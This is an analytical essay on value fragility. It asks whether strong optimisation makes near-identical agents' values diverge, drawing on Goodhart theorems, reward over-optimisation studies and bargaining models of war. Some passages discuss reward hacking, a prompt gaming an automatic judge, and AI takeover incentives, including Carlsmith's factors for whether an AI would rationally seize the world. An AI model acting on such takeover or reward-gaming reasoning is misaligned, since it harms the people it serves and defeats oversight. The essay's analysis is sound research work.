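# Whether strong optimisation turns small value differences between aligned agents into conflict

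## What is the claim, and what counts as conflict?

Value fragility is the claim that a future optimised hard for one set of values is worth little when judged by a slightly different set. Writers on artificial intelligence developed it as a reason to worry about machines whose goals are almost human, but the reasoning is not specific to machines. If it holds generally, any two powerful agents with nearly the same values would each find the other's ideal future close to worthless, and they might fight over which future comes about.

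In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander imagines two people, Mr Red and Ms Green, who seem to mean the same thing by "happiness". Both think a millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain, and that Costa Rica is happier than North Korea. He suggests they could agree on 99.9% of questions about happiness and never notice that they had learned slightly different concepts. In his example, Finns rate their lives more highly than Costa Ricans do but feel less positive emotion. Red and Green disagree about which of these two countries is happier, because Red's concept gives more weight to the rating and Green's to the emotion.

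While Red and Green have only ordinary power, the difference hardly matters. Each would cure diseases and relieve poverty, since healthy, well-fed people tend to do better on both measures. With unlimited power, they would run out of such projects. Red might then fill the world with beings who judge their lives perfect but feel almost nothing, and Green might fill it with beings who feel constant delight but never judge their lives. Each could then find hardly any happiness in the world the other had made.

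### Putting numbers on the disagreement

Economists describe what an agent wants with a *utility function*, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. *Strong optimisation* means searching a very large set of possible outcomes for the one that scores highest. A mayor who picks the best of ten budgets optimises weakly, however much she cares, because the budgets are similar. An agent that can rearrange matter as it likes can optimise much more strongly, because its options include worlds nobody has ever seen.

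Suppose each agent scores its own best future at 1 and a world with nothing of value in it at 0. An agent's *stake*, written d, is how much its score drops if the other agent's best future comes about instead of its own. Red's stake is 0.05 if it scores Green's best future at 0.95, and 0.9 if it scores that future at 0.1. A stake exceeds 1 when an agent considers the other's best future worse than a world with nothing of value, and the two agents' stakes can differ. Value fragility is the claim that under strong optimisation, a small difference between utility functions produces a stake near 1.

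Suppose, with invented numbers, that both stakes are 0.7. Red's ideal world gives Red 1 and Green 0.3, Green's ideal world gives the reverse, and an even division of the world gives each of them 0.65. If no better outcomes are available, all three lie on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of outcomes in which neither agent can do better without the other doing worse. The *disagreement point* is what each agent gets if bargaining fails. Suppose failure means a war that each side is equally likely to win, and the *cost of fighting*, c, is 0.1 for each side whoever wins. Each agent then expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.55 from war, so both prefer the even division.

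A *conflict* is a struggle that leaves both sides worse off than some agreement they could have made. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022), which is about artificial general intelligences (AIs with abilities as broad as a person's), Jesse Clifton uses a somewhat broader test, counting an outcome as costly conflict whenever all the parties would have preferred some other outcome. Even a war with a clear victor passes this test, because the loser could have handed over the same prize without a battle and spared both sides the damage. The exceptions are agents that may prefer fighting to any settlement, such as a purely spiteful agent, whose only aim is the other's loss, or one that would rather punish for ever than accept less than its preferred terms. Clifton thinks both cases unlikely.

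### How the claim developed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the original case in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He argued that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system that reliably inherits the details of human morals. He asked readers to imagine a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks one. A mind without boredom would replay a single perfected experience until the end of time. One that did not care whether its feelings corresponded to anything real would enjoy the sensation of discovery without ever discovering anything. One with no concern for subjective experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky thought there was more than one value whose loss alone would remove almost all the future's worth, though he did not think this was true of every value.

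*No Easy Eutopia* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, later put this idea in simple mathematical terms by treating the value of the future as a product of many factors. If any factor is zero, the total is zero, and milder flaws compound. For example, ten hypothetical factors of 0.9 each multiply to about 0.35.

Yudkowsky was comparing human values with the goals of something like a paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that takes whatever action yields the most paperclips. He did not discuss two nearly identical agents or a fight between them. As the AI researcher Katja Grace has pointed out, his examples also involve a very particular kind of small difference, the deletion of a whole component of human value. Red and Green value the same two things but weigh them differently.

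Alexander applied the worry to people. He started from a statistical pattern that Thrasymachus, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, had described. Even when two qualities are closely correlated, whoever has the most of one rarely has the most of the other. The person with the strongest arm, for example, usually doesn't have the strongest grip. Alexander argued that moral views show something similar. People formed them on the same familiar cases, so stealing from the poor is wrong under all of them. Taken to extremes, however, utilitarianism would mean covering the universe with rats on heroin, while religious morality would mean singing endless hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

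Alexander then doubted his own comparison. The person with the strongest arm still has a pretty good grip, whereas a believer would find a universe of drugged rats abominable, nowhere near second best. He thought a map of the San Francisco Bay Area's trains fitted better, because the red and green lines share a route from Balboa Park to West Oakland but end on opposite sides of the map. The choice of comparison matters because the stakes are small if values diverge like arm and grip strength, and enormous if they diverge like the train lines. Alexander could picture both vividly but had no mathematical way to tell which describes morality.

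The usual formal argument for value fragility is called extremal Goodhart. It holds that two scores that rise together across familiar outcomes may stop doing so across the far larger set that strong optimisation searches. In *An even deeper atheism* (January 2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith pointed out that the argument has no obvious limit on how small a difference in values it covers, so it should also apply between people. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, might split on reflection into factions with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure, each seeing the others' paradise as no better than paperclips. Taken to its conclusion, the reasoning makes everyone a "paperclipper" to everyone else, and even to their own later self if a moving book or indigestion has changed their values.

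Carlsmith explores this view but does not hold it. He thinks a great many people, if they ran the future, would make it far better than one full of paperclips, and he is wary of dwelling on the question at all. He thinks much of the trouble comes from imagining any single agent as dictator of the universe. If so, the problem looks less like one of values than of the balance of power.

Carlsmith stated the claim in general form in a follow-up essay of August 2024. If agents A and B have slightly different values, one should expect by default that a future optimised very intensely for A's values will be quite low in value by B's. He left open whether this is true and asked for more rigorous work on when it holds. Yudkowsky had asked how people would like a machine's future, and Carlsmith also asked how a machine would like a human one. This made value fragility a claim about motives for conflict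 as well as about how good the future would be, because a machine that expects to find the human future nearly worthless has more to gain by seizing control, and so more reason to try even if the attempt may well fail.

### From different futures to a fight

The argument from small differences to conflict has three steps:

1. The two agents' best futures differ.
2. Each agent loses a great deal if the other's best future comes about.
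3. The two therefore fight.

It is easy to slide from one to the next, and each can hold while the next fails.

The stake can be low even when two agents' best futures differ. Someone who wants to hire the person with the strongest arm in the gym and someone who wants the strongest grip will choose different people, but neither will be much disappointed with the other's choice. Care for the other agent also lowers the stake. If one of Red's goals is for Green to get some of what Green wants, Red's ideal world will contain a fair amount that Green likes. Carlsmith calls this care "niceness", and an agent can have it even when the two agents' other values differ sharply. How often strong optimisation still raises the stake depends on the agents' values and the options open to them.

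Agents can also have a high stake and still live in peace. People have never shared a single utility function, as Carlsmith observes, and few would welcome a stranger as all-powerful ruler. They live together partly because checks and balances, and other people's power, stop any stranger from ruling that way. In the invented example above, Red and Green each had a stake of 0.7, and both still preferred dividing the world to fighting over it. The stake measures how much they have to bargain about, but whether they reach a bargain also depends on other facts about them.

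A fight also doesn't require high stakes. The causes of war between rational parties that Clifton lists include private information about strength or resolve and the inability to make binding promises. Either could lead to conflict between agents with similar values.

Carlsmith points out that an AI that could seize the world very easily might do so even if a human-run world already gave it 99% of what it could get, just to gain the remaining 1%. If the takeover met no resistance and wasted nothing, it would not count as conflict in the sense defined above, even if the humans lost a great deal, because no agreement could have left both sides better off. An argument that agents won't fight therefore doesn't guarantee that the weaker one will keep anything.

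### Similar minds and similar values

Value fragility often appears alongside a claim about where differences in values come from, which Carlsmith calls "extremely non-convergent reflection". According to this claim, two agents with slightly different desires and ethical convictions will still have at least somewhat different values after each has thought them through. Value fragility concerns how much harm such a difference does once strong optimisation begins.

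Either claim could be true without the other. A wide range of people might reach the same values through reflection, even if any slightly different set of values would lead to a terrible future. Or reflection might leave people with slightly different values, but the differences might do them little harm. An ordinary person should expect to dislike almost anybody else's ideal future only if both claims are true.

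Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the fullest recent statement of the case for scattering. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot will still be near each other, but after a hundred miles, slight differences in direction will have put them far apart. Similarly, people may agree about morality now only because nobody has walked very far yet. Two people could both arrive at classical utilitarianism and still disagree about which experiences are best, or about what sort of brain produces them most efficiently.

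The image assumes that reflection proceeds at least partly at random, and some of it surely does not. People who disagree about euthanasia may differ only over its likely effects on society, which better evidence could settle. Forethought also grants that people are more likely to converge if there are objective moral truths to find, though they might learn those truths and not care to act on them. Carlsmith describes the hope that human values will robustly converge as convenient and so far undefended. Whether they will converge is an open empirical question. The argument about conflict doesn't need an answer, because it can start with two agents whose utility functions already differ slightly, for whatever reason.

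### Aligned with whom?

The phrase "aligned agents" is ambiguous, and the size of the difference between two such agents depends on what it means.

"Aligned" can mean that the agents are aligned with each other, so that their utility functions are the same or nearly so. If the functions match exactly, the agents have nothing to fight about. Having similar minds is not enough. Carlsmith counts two perfect egoists, Bob and Sally, as a standard case of misalignment because Bob wants good things for Bob and Sally wants them for Sally, even though their psychology might otherwise be identical.

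It can also mean that both agents are aligned with the same people. Both try to serve the same company, or humanity as a whole, but each slightly misunderstands, in its own way, what that involves. Carlsmith imagines AIs that try to be helpful, harmless and honest with slightly skewed concepts of all three. Red and Green would be in this position if somebody told both to make the same population happy.

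Or each agent may be aligned with its own *principal*, the person or group it acts for. This is the usual sense of "intent alignment", which the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (2022) defines as AI systems trying to do what their overseers want. As *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk* points out, the definition generally covers only the relation between one principal and one agent, and leaves open how that agent relates to anyone else. Lawyers for opposing parties can both be perfectly loyal and want opposite verdicts. Their aims differ as much as their clients' do, even though both lawyers are aligned in this sense.

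The Center on Long-Term Risk uses "unendorsed conflict" to mean conflict that results from a series of AI decisions that none of the human principals would endorse after proper reflection. Its researchers doubt that intent alignment is always enough to prevent it. Two AIs could each serve their principal faithfully but commit early to incompatible demands and start a war that neither principal wanted.

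## When does stronger optimisation drive similar values apart?

Carlsmith asked for more rigorous work on when value fragility holds. A fair amount of mathematics is relevant, though most of it concerns a machine that pursues an imperfect copy of somebody's goals. It also applies to two agents, A and B, if we let A choose the future and treat A's utility function as the imperfect copy of B's. The results range from almost no loss for B to the loss of everything, mainly because "a small difference" can mean several things.

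### A cap on every outcome

Suppose the two utility functions never differ by more than some amount e, whatever the outcome. Let a be the outcome A likes best and b the outcome B likes best. B's loss when A chooses has a limit, and the proof takes three lines:

1. B's score for a is at least A's score for a, minus e.
2. A's score for a is at least A's score for b, because a is A's favourite.
3. A's score for b is at least B's score for b, minus e.

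So B scores a no more than 2e below b, and the same holds with the agents swapped. If e is 0.02, neither can lose more than 0.04. The proof doesn't depend on the number of options, so a harder search cannot raise the loss above 2e. The limit is tighter on the scale used for the stake, where each agent scores its own best future at 1. A scores a at 1, so B scores it at least 1 − e, and B's stake is at most e.

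A slight change of weights is a difference of this kind. Suppose Red and Green have a fixed stock of resources, and each unit can produce either one unit of life satisfaction or one unit of joy. Red gives satisfaction a weight of 51 and joy 49, and Green does the reverse. Red would use everything for satisfaction and Green would use everything for joy, so their ideal worlds have nothing in common. But Green values Red's ideal world at 49/51 of its own, so its stake is only about 0.04. With weights of 60 and 40, the stake would be a third.

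In Alexander's story, Red and Green each find hardly any happiness in the other's world. A small difference in how they weigh joy and satisfaction can't produce that. Green would have to think satisfaction without joy nearly worthless, and then the two already disagree enormously about Red's world, even if neither has had reason to notice. The cap on their disagreement has to hold for outcomes nobody has ever seen, and agreement about familiar cases doesn't guarantee that it will.

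A difference that looks slight can also break the cap. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a machine that moves between three states. It spends most of its time in an ordinary state, which gives no reward. From there it can reach a middle state, which gives a reward of −1 for every step it stays, and then a goal state with a large reward, before returning to the ordinary state for another long wait. The person it works for values the middle state only as a means to the goal. If the machine credits the middle state with even a twentieth of the goal's reward, and the goal is valuable but hard to revisit, the machine will stay in the middle state for ever, and no policy is worse by the person's values.

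An example with invented numbers shows how this fits with the 2e bound. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1,000 and the machine reaches it about once in 1,000 steps, so the best plan is worth about 1 per step to the person. Staying in the middle scores 50 per step by the machine's measure but is worth −1 per step to the person, so e is 51. This error should be compared with the best plan's value of 1 per step, rather than with the 1,000 for reaching the goal, because the machine is choosing between whole ways of behaving. On that scale, a bound of 102 is too loose to rule anything out.

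### Scores that rise and fall together

People who call two sets of values similar often mean that the scores are highly correlated, which is a looser condition than a cap. Suppose each agent's scores across all the options follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same average and spread, and the correlation between the two agents' scores is 0.95. Measured in standard deviations from the average, B's score is then 0.95 times A's score plus a random part unrelated to A's score. When A picks its favourite, the random part averages zero, so B expects 95% of what A gets. This is also 95% of what B could have expected from its own favourite.

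The table works this out for searches of different sizes, in standard deviations above the average option.

| Options searched | B's score for B's favourite | B's score for A's favourite | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.46 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.08 | 0.16 |
| 1 million | 4.86 | 4.62 | 0.24 |
| 1 billion | 6.09 | 5.78 | 0.30 |

B's loss keeps growing as the search widens, but very slowly, and B always keeps 95% of the achievable score. B's stake is 0.05 at every size of search if the average option is worth nothing to B, and smaller if it is worth something. The chance that both agents have the same favourite option falls towards zero as the search widens, much as the person with the strongest arms often doesn't have the strongest grip, but the agents lose little from this difference.

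According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat the measure as the true goal plus a discrepancy. They prove that when both parts are normal and independent, the correlation between measure and goal among the top-scoring options falls to zero, but extremely slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this the benign form because the goal keeps increasing without limit, even though the measure becomes a poor guide to which of the top options is better. They found that this also holds when the discrepancy depends on the goal, provided both remain normal and the goal varies more than the discrepancy.

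### Rare and enormous differences

A high correlation is no guarantee, however. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that A scores options exactly as B does, except that A adds 100 to one option in a million. On average, B scores these rare options no higher or lower than the rest. If B's scores have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between the two agents' scores is 0.995, higher than in the table.

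In a search of 1,000 options, A almost certainly finds none of the rare ones and picks what B would have picked. In a search of a million, there is a 63% chance that at least one turns up. If one does, A will take it, and B will get something barely better than average instead of an option nearly five standard deviations above average.

An even longer search would eventually help B in this example, because A would find thousands of the rare options and could choose among them by the standards it shares with B. A longer search doesn't help B in this way if the difference between their values is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme differences are far more common than under a bell curve. (Wealth is heavy-tailed, unlike height.) However long A searches, it keeps finding rarer options that it gives a bigger bonus.

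*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats a score as the sum of true value and an independent error, and considers only options that score above a threshold. It proves that if the error has a heavy tail and true value has a sufficiently lighter one, the expected true value of these options falls back to the average across all options as the threshold rises. This happens because an extreme score almost always comes from one extreme error, which carries no information about true value. If the error has a light tail and true value has no upper limit, expected true value rises without limit.

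They also studied a common safeguard, penalising a language model for straying from its original behaviour. If the scores of ordinary outputs have a heavy tail, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score while remaining almost indistinguishable from the original, by very occasionally producing an output that is greatly overrated. For the same reason, two agents that behave alike nearly all the time could be pursuing scores that differ in the rare cases that matter most.

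El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied how the goal changes as selection becomes stricter, in a case where the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the discrepancy follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution. The goal improves at first, then drops sharply, and in the limit returns to its value without selection. They call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure further is useless and strong when it is harmful.

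When the discrepancies between measure and goal are heavy-tailed, their rule of thumb is that strong selection is safe only if the two are very highly correlated. At a correlation of 0.9, selecting more strictly than the top 49% can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and choosing safely from the top 1% requires a correlation of about 0.99995. For normally distributed discrepancies, a correlation of 0.95 is plenty, as the table shows.

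The effect of stronger optimisation depends on whether the goal or the discrepancy has the heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also let both follow power laws, and when the goal had the heavier tail, the measure tracked it very well at extreme values. So if two agents both value something whose best instances are vastly better than its ordinary ones, and disagree only about lesser matters, searching harder should bring their choices closer together.

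B can do worse than average if the difference depends on how good the option is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the discrepancy between the measure and the goal averages zero at every level of the goal but has its heaviest tail where the goal is lowest. Maximising the measure then drives the goal towards minus infinity. In a milder example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, the goal falls to its minimum. In such cases, an agent in B's position could have a stake above 1.

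Even a return to average can be a disaster if the average option is bad. The average of ten job applicants is a competent employee, but the average way to arrange matter is probably rubble. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models this by assuming that most outcomes are worth close to nothing, while the present state of the world is worth a good deal. A superintelligent robot with a random goal will do much more harm than a robot that acts at random, because it will rearrange the world to suit its goal, while the other will just fall over.

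They prove that a highly capable agent avoids catastrophe in this setting only if its objective contains a vast amount of information about what people want. An objective that contains less does more harm than leaving things alone if the agent pursues it without limit. But an objective with only a little of that information can still improve on the status quo if the agent pursues it gently enough.

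Their theorem makes the strong assumption that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. They also prove a version in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value, but the values of different groups are still independent. Real agents generalise much better than that, at least in familiar situations. After learning that people dislike one kind of blackout, an agent can guess that they would dislike another. If two agents generalise from the same cases in similar ways, their scores for unseen outcomes may stay correlated, and the return to average need not follow.

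### When one agent leaves something out

Yudkowsky's hypothetical mind without boredom lacks one human value, and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when such an omission is ruinous. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a robot a utility function that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot maximises it.

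Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute it ignores ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to increase an attribute it does count, so that state would not be final.

How much this hurts depends on the rest of the set-up. Their running example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four can add up to no more than 100. The designer would do best with 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that optimises only revenue and engagement pushes both to about 7.1. If the other two can't fall below zero, the total is about 14.1, which is 29% below the best possible. If the system gave the two neglected attributes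 half their proper weight, the total would be 19.0, a loss of only 5%.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem, which covers unlimited loss, requires two conditions. The first is that any change to the world, taken far enough, becomes impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the feasible states that the person scores above any given level form a compact set.) Diminishing returns can ensure this, for instance when resource use and benefits each add up across attributes, the resources needed for a further unit of any attribute never fall close to zero, and the benefit of each further unit, relative to the resources it uses, shrinks towards zero. The second condition is that at least one ignored attribute can fall very low.

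For any level of utility, however low, the robot will eventually take the person below it if the first condition holds and an ignored attribute can fall far enough. This is true whichever attributes the robot counts and whatever method it uses to optimise. If the first condition doesn't hold, at least one incomplete utility function avoids this outcome.

For two agents, the theorem applies more narrowly than its conclusion suggests. It requires that A give no weight to some attribute that B values, that A and B draw on the same resources, and that A keep optimising until it has nothing left to gain. If A cares even slightly about everything B cares about, and its returns diminish steeply enough, A will secure the first units of each attribute, which take few resources, and never drive any of them to its minimum. But if A gives no weight to something B values, the loss can be as great as Yudkowsky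 feared.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The robot can leave the unmentioned attributes exactly as it found them, so that every gain by its own measure is also a gain for the person. Or the person can keep revising the robot's goals as conditions change. Using both leads to the person's best outcome. Both remedies restrain how the robot acts on its values without bringing those values closer to the person's.

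### Over-optimisation in language models

Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then push a language model towards answers that score well on it. The reward model captures people's preferences imperfectly. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied what happens as this optimisation gets stronger. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), they found that the gap between the reward model's score and true quality widens along predictable curves. True quality rose at first, then stalled or fell.

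In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, a newer and larger study, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to stand in for human judgement. They trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, each small model selected the answer it scored highest from up to 8,192, and the large model then scored that answer.

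The best true score that a small model could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For labels without added noise, this formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Aouad and colleagues compare the process to using noisy comparisons to choose among independent draws from a bell curve. Their result is therefore closest to the correlated normal scores in the table above, where an imperfect copy still gives most, but not all, of the benefit.

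The experiment is only partly reassuring, for two reasons. The growth law describes where true quality peaks for each small model, so it doesn't show how far quality falls after that. And 8,192 answers from an ordinary language model are a tiny search compared with the one imagined in arguments for value fragility, and they include few really strange options.

The decline that Gao and colleagues saw does not fit the normal case, where B's score only rises as A searches harder. Heavy-tailed errors could cause such a decline, but Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. Most of the scores they sampled looked roughly normal, though one test, on random strings of text, was ambiguous. When they deliberately searched for text that one of the models would overrate, the score rose very little. They caution that real errors are probably not independent of quality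 and that future reward models could have heavier tails. I tentatively think that omitted qualities, or errors that worsen as answers grow stranger, are likelier causes than heavy tails.

Optimising an imperfect measure does not always produce a rise and then a fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites work by Khalaf and colleagues that distinguishes four patterns under selection, including steady improvement and immediate decline. For instance, a measure that overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks them correctly.

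Wahi also reports a case from a working system, in which an automatic judge graded the reasons that a model gave for its decisions. A rewritten prompt raised the share of reasons that passed from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but the model's precision in identifying defects didn't change. This is an example of the weak form of Goodhart's law, because optimising the difference between the score and the task neither improved nor reduced precision.

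### Which kind of difference do real values have?

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that small differences in values need not be catastrophic. People's values would probably differ even after long reflection, and the same person might reach different values depending on accidents in how they reflected. "Human values" therefore covers a range, and an AI whose values fall within it would be no worse, in expectation, than some other human in charge. Grace allows that this might still be a great loss compared with having one's own way, but that concern would apply to other people as well as to AI.

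Grace also asks for an example of a utility function that is very close to a human one and yet disastrous. Grace considers an AI that values satisfaction "a smidgen more relative to joy than it should". The arithmetic for Red and Green supports the doubt that such a small difference would be disastrous, since weights of 51 and 49 gave a stake of only 0.04.

The best-known part of Grace's case compares values to faces. A drawing without a nose doesn't look like a typical human face, so by Yudkowsky's reasoning faces are fragile too. Yet machine-learning systems that generate faces hardly ever leave out the nose. People omit things when they write a list from memory, but a system that learns from many examples makes smaller errors of a different kind. Grace thinks that if AI learns values as well as it learns faces, the errors may be small enough.

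The analogy is imperfect because a face generator produces typical faces, whereas strong optimisation would select the most face-like image possible, which could look very odd even if typical samples look fine. Grace expects errors to shrink as training data grows, and measurements by Aouad and colleagues support that, but the improvement is slow. Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the square root of that number's logarithm by only about 40%.

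Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, writing for Forethought, describe two classical utilitarians who disagree about which experiences are best, which is something like the example Grace wanted. They call such unsettled questions "free parameters", and what pleasure is would be another. The possible experiences include many that no one has ever had. If no objective moral facts guide the choice, Moorhouse and MacAskill see no reason for the two to settle on the same answer. They compare such agreement to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

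Other views have even more parameters. People have to decide what counts as welfare, whether anything besides welfare matters, how to trade one good against another, and how fast the returns to each diminish. They also have to decide how to reflect, for example how much to trust a first intuition when it conflicts with a simpler theory.

Weak optimisation hides these disagreements, as it did for Red and Green. With much more power, someone who thinks welfare is pleasure might move the world towards undifferentiated bliss, in which people have hardly any preferences left. Someone who thinks welfare is preference satisfaction could see that as a change for the worse.

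This is a good argument that the two utilitarians' favourite futures will differ, but how much each would lose in the other's future depends on how it values the other's favourite experience. Suppose each would fill the universe with its own favourite experience, which it scores at 1 per unit of matter. If B scores A's favourite at 0.95, B loses 0.05 per unit, however many galaxies A fills. If B scores it at 0.01, the loss is 0.99 per unit. A and B could both be utilitarians in either case.

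Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the loss to be large because they think a mostly great future is a narrow target, as they argue in *No Easy Eutopia*. Without that premise, the free parameters could produce differences as small as those for the correlated scores in the table. The argument is also weaker for agents whose values saturate, because modest resources give them nearly everything they want.

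Grace's evidence comes from things people can already recognise and judge, such as faces. Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss experiences that nobody has had, and it is unclear how much less one person would value another's favourite than their own. If the difference is small, the two utilitarians lose little from a harder search. If nearly all the value is in a few rare experiences and the two disagree about which ones, a harder search takes each of them further from what the other wants.

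## Does wanting different futures give agents a reason to fight?

Having a lot at stake is not by itself a reason to fight, because fighting is a wasteful way to settle a dispute. Political scientists face the same puzzle when they try to explain why governments that want incompatible things go to war instead of agreeing on the likely result and skipping the war.

### The bargaining range

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave this puzzle its standard form. A common explanation of war is that both governments expected to gain more from it than they would lose. Fearon thought this was not enough. He imagined two people dividing $100. If they can't agree on a split, each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum, with a 50% chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each of them, so both expect to gain by it. Yet any split that gives each of them more than $30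 leaves both better off than a fight. To explain a war, one has to show what stopped the two sides from reaching such a deal.

In Fearon's general model, states A and B dispute something they can divide, such as territory. Each scores having all of it at 1 and having none at 0. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and the fighting lowers each side's score by some amount, whoever wins. If each values territory in proportion to its size, A's expected score from war is p minus A's reduction, so A prefers any larger share to fighting. B prefers a deal to fighting if A's share is less than p plus B's reduction. The shares between these limits form the *bargaining range*.

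The same reasoning works for two agents, A and B, that want different futures. Suppose each has a stake of d and would lose c by fighting. Let x be A's share of the stake, where x = 1 means A's best future comes about and x = 0 means B's does.

1. Under a deal, A scores 1 − d + xd. This is what B's best future is worth to A, plus A's share of the difference.
2. From a fight, A expects 1 − d + pd − c.
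3. A therefore prefers the deal if xd is more than pd − c, which means that x is above p − c/d.
4. B's share is 1 − x and its chance of winning is 1 − p, so by the same steps B prefers the deal if x is below p + c/d.

These limits lie on either side of p, so whenever c is positive there is a deal that both agents prefer to fighting. The simplest deal gives A a share equal to its chance of winning. Each agent then gets the share it would have expected to win by fighting, without losing c.

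Fearon's model has no separate d because he measures the costs of fighting relative to the benefits of winning. He notes that two states with little to gain from beating each other would have large costs in this sense, even if neither expected much damage. Dividing c by d makes this comparison explicit and explains why similar values make bargaining easier.

The result rests on three assumptions, none of which Fearon considers particularly strong. One is that both sides know there is a single true probability of winning, even if their estimates of it differ. Another is that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, so each is at least as happy with half the prize as with a coin toss for all of it, though Fearon suggests Hitler may have been an exception. If the sides dislike risk, the range of deals both would accept gets wider, and such deals exist even when war costs nothing.

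Fearon also assumes that the sides can divide the prize. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which is hard to share. But states can pay each other or bring other issues into the deal. For example, the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Mafia families have apparently avoided wars by drawing lots for construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that a bargaining range exists even when the prize is indivisible.

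Lotteries matter especially for agents with utility functions. An agent that sees no value in getting only part of the world might reject half of it, even if the other side thinks the offer is generous. But a lottery that gives the agent its best future with the same probability as winning a war is the same gamble without the damage. The loser must accept the result, though, and may have no reason to.

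Fearon's result shows that a deal better than fighting exists, but the two sides still have to find it and keep to it. They may fail because they have private information or can't rely on each other's promises. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that when private information is the obstacle, the problem is incentives rather than a lack of ability, so smarter agents won't necessarily avoid it.

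### What a larger stake changes

The table uses invented numbers. Each agent has an even chance of winning, and a fight costs each of them 0.02.

| Stake (d) | Shares for A that both prefer to war | Score from war | Score from surrender | Score from an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | any | 0.965 | 0.97 | 0.985 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 to 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
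| 0.9 | 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

When the stake is 0.03, any split is better for an agent than war, even one that gives the other side everything. An agent that surrenders loses 0.03, while one that fights at even odds loses 0.035 on average, with 0.015 from the chance of defeat and 0.02 from the fighting itself. At those odds, surrender is better than war whenever the stake is less than twice the loss from the fighting itself.

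At a stake of 0.9, an even split is better than war for both agents by exactly 0.02, the same margin as in all the other rows. A larger stake narrows the range of shares that both would accept, but never eliminates it. Each agent would still much rather fight than surrender, so war looks inevitable if they consider only those two options. Arguments from value fragility to conflict often rest on that comparison alone.

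A narrow range of acceptable deals leaves less room for mistakes. If A demands 60% of the stake, B will accept when the stake is 0.1 but prefer to fight when it is 0.9. At the larger stake, B would still do better to make a counter-offer than to start a war, but a small misjudgement about what the other side will accept can end the talks.

These figures use a fixed cost of fighting, but the cost may vary with the stake. The width of the range depends on the ratio c/d, so a small stake doesn't widen the range if the cost of fighting is proportionally small. With a stake of 0.03 and a cost of 0.0007, the range is about as narrow as in the last row, though the fight would do little harm to either side. A dispute over a very large stake might lead to a more destructive war, which would widen the range again.

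It also matters who suffers the harm from fighting. Fearon sets aside wars in which leaders enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. An AI agent could be in a similar position if it cared about winning for its principal but gave too little weight to the damage its principal would suffer. Its c would then be lower than its principal's, and it would reject some deals that the principal would accept.

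### When one side can simply take what it wants

If A is almost sure to win and would lose almost nothing by fighting, a deal still exists, but B may get very little from it. Suppose A would win with probability 0.99, a fight would lower each side's score by 0.001, and the stake is 0.9. A will accept no less than about 98.9% of the stake. B scores at most about 0.11 from such a deal, compared with 0.55 from an even split and 0.10 from surrender.

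In the extreme case where A is certain to win at no cost, A has nothing to gain from a deal. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) uses Fearon's model to study conflict between people and AI systems, but only covers AI with roughly human-level power. Goldstein thinks the costs of conflict shrink as the gap in power grows, so bargaining models don't apply to people who step on anthills.

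Carlsmith has studied the choice from the stronger side's point of view. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), he lists five factors that determine whether an AI would rationally try to take over the world:

- Non-takeover satisfaction is how much the AI values its best option that doesn't involve a takeover.
- Ambition is how much it values the situation it expects after a successful takeover.
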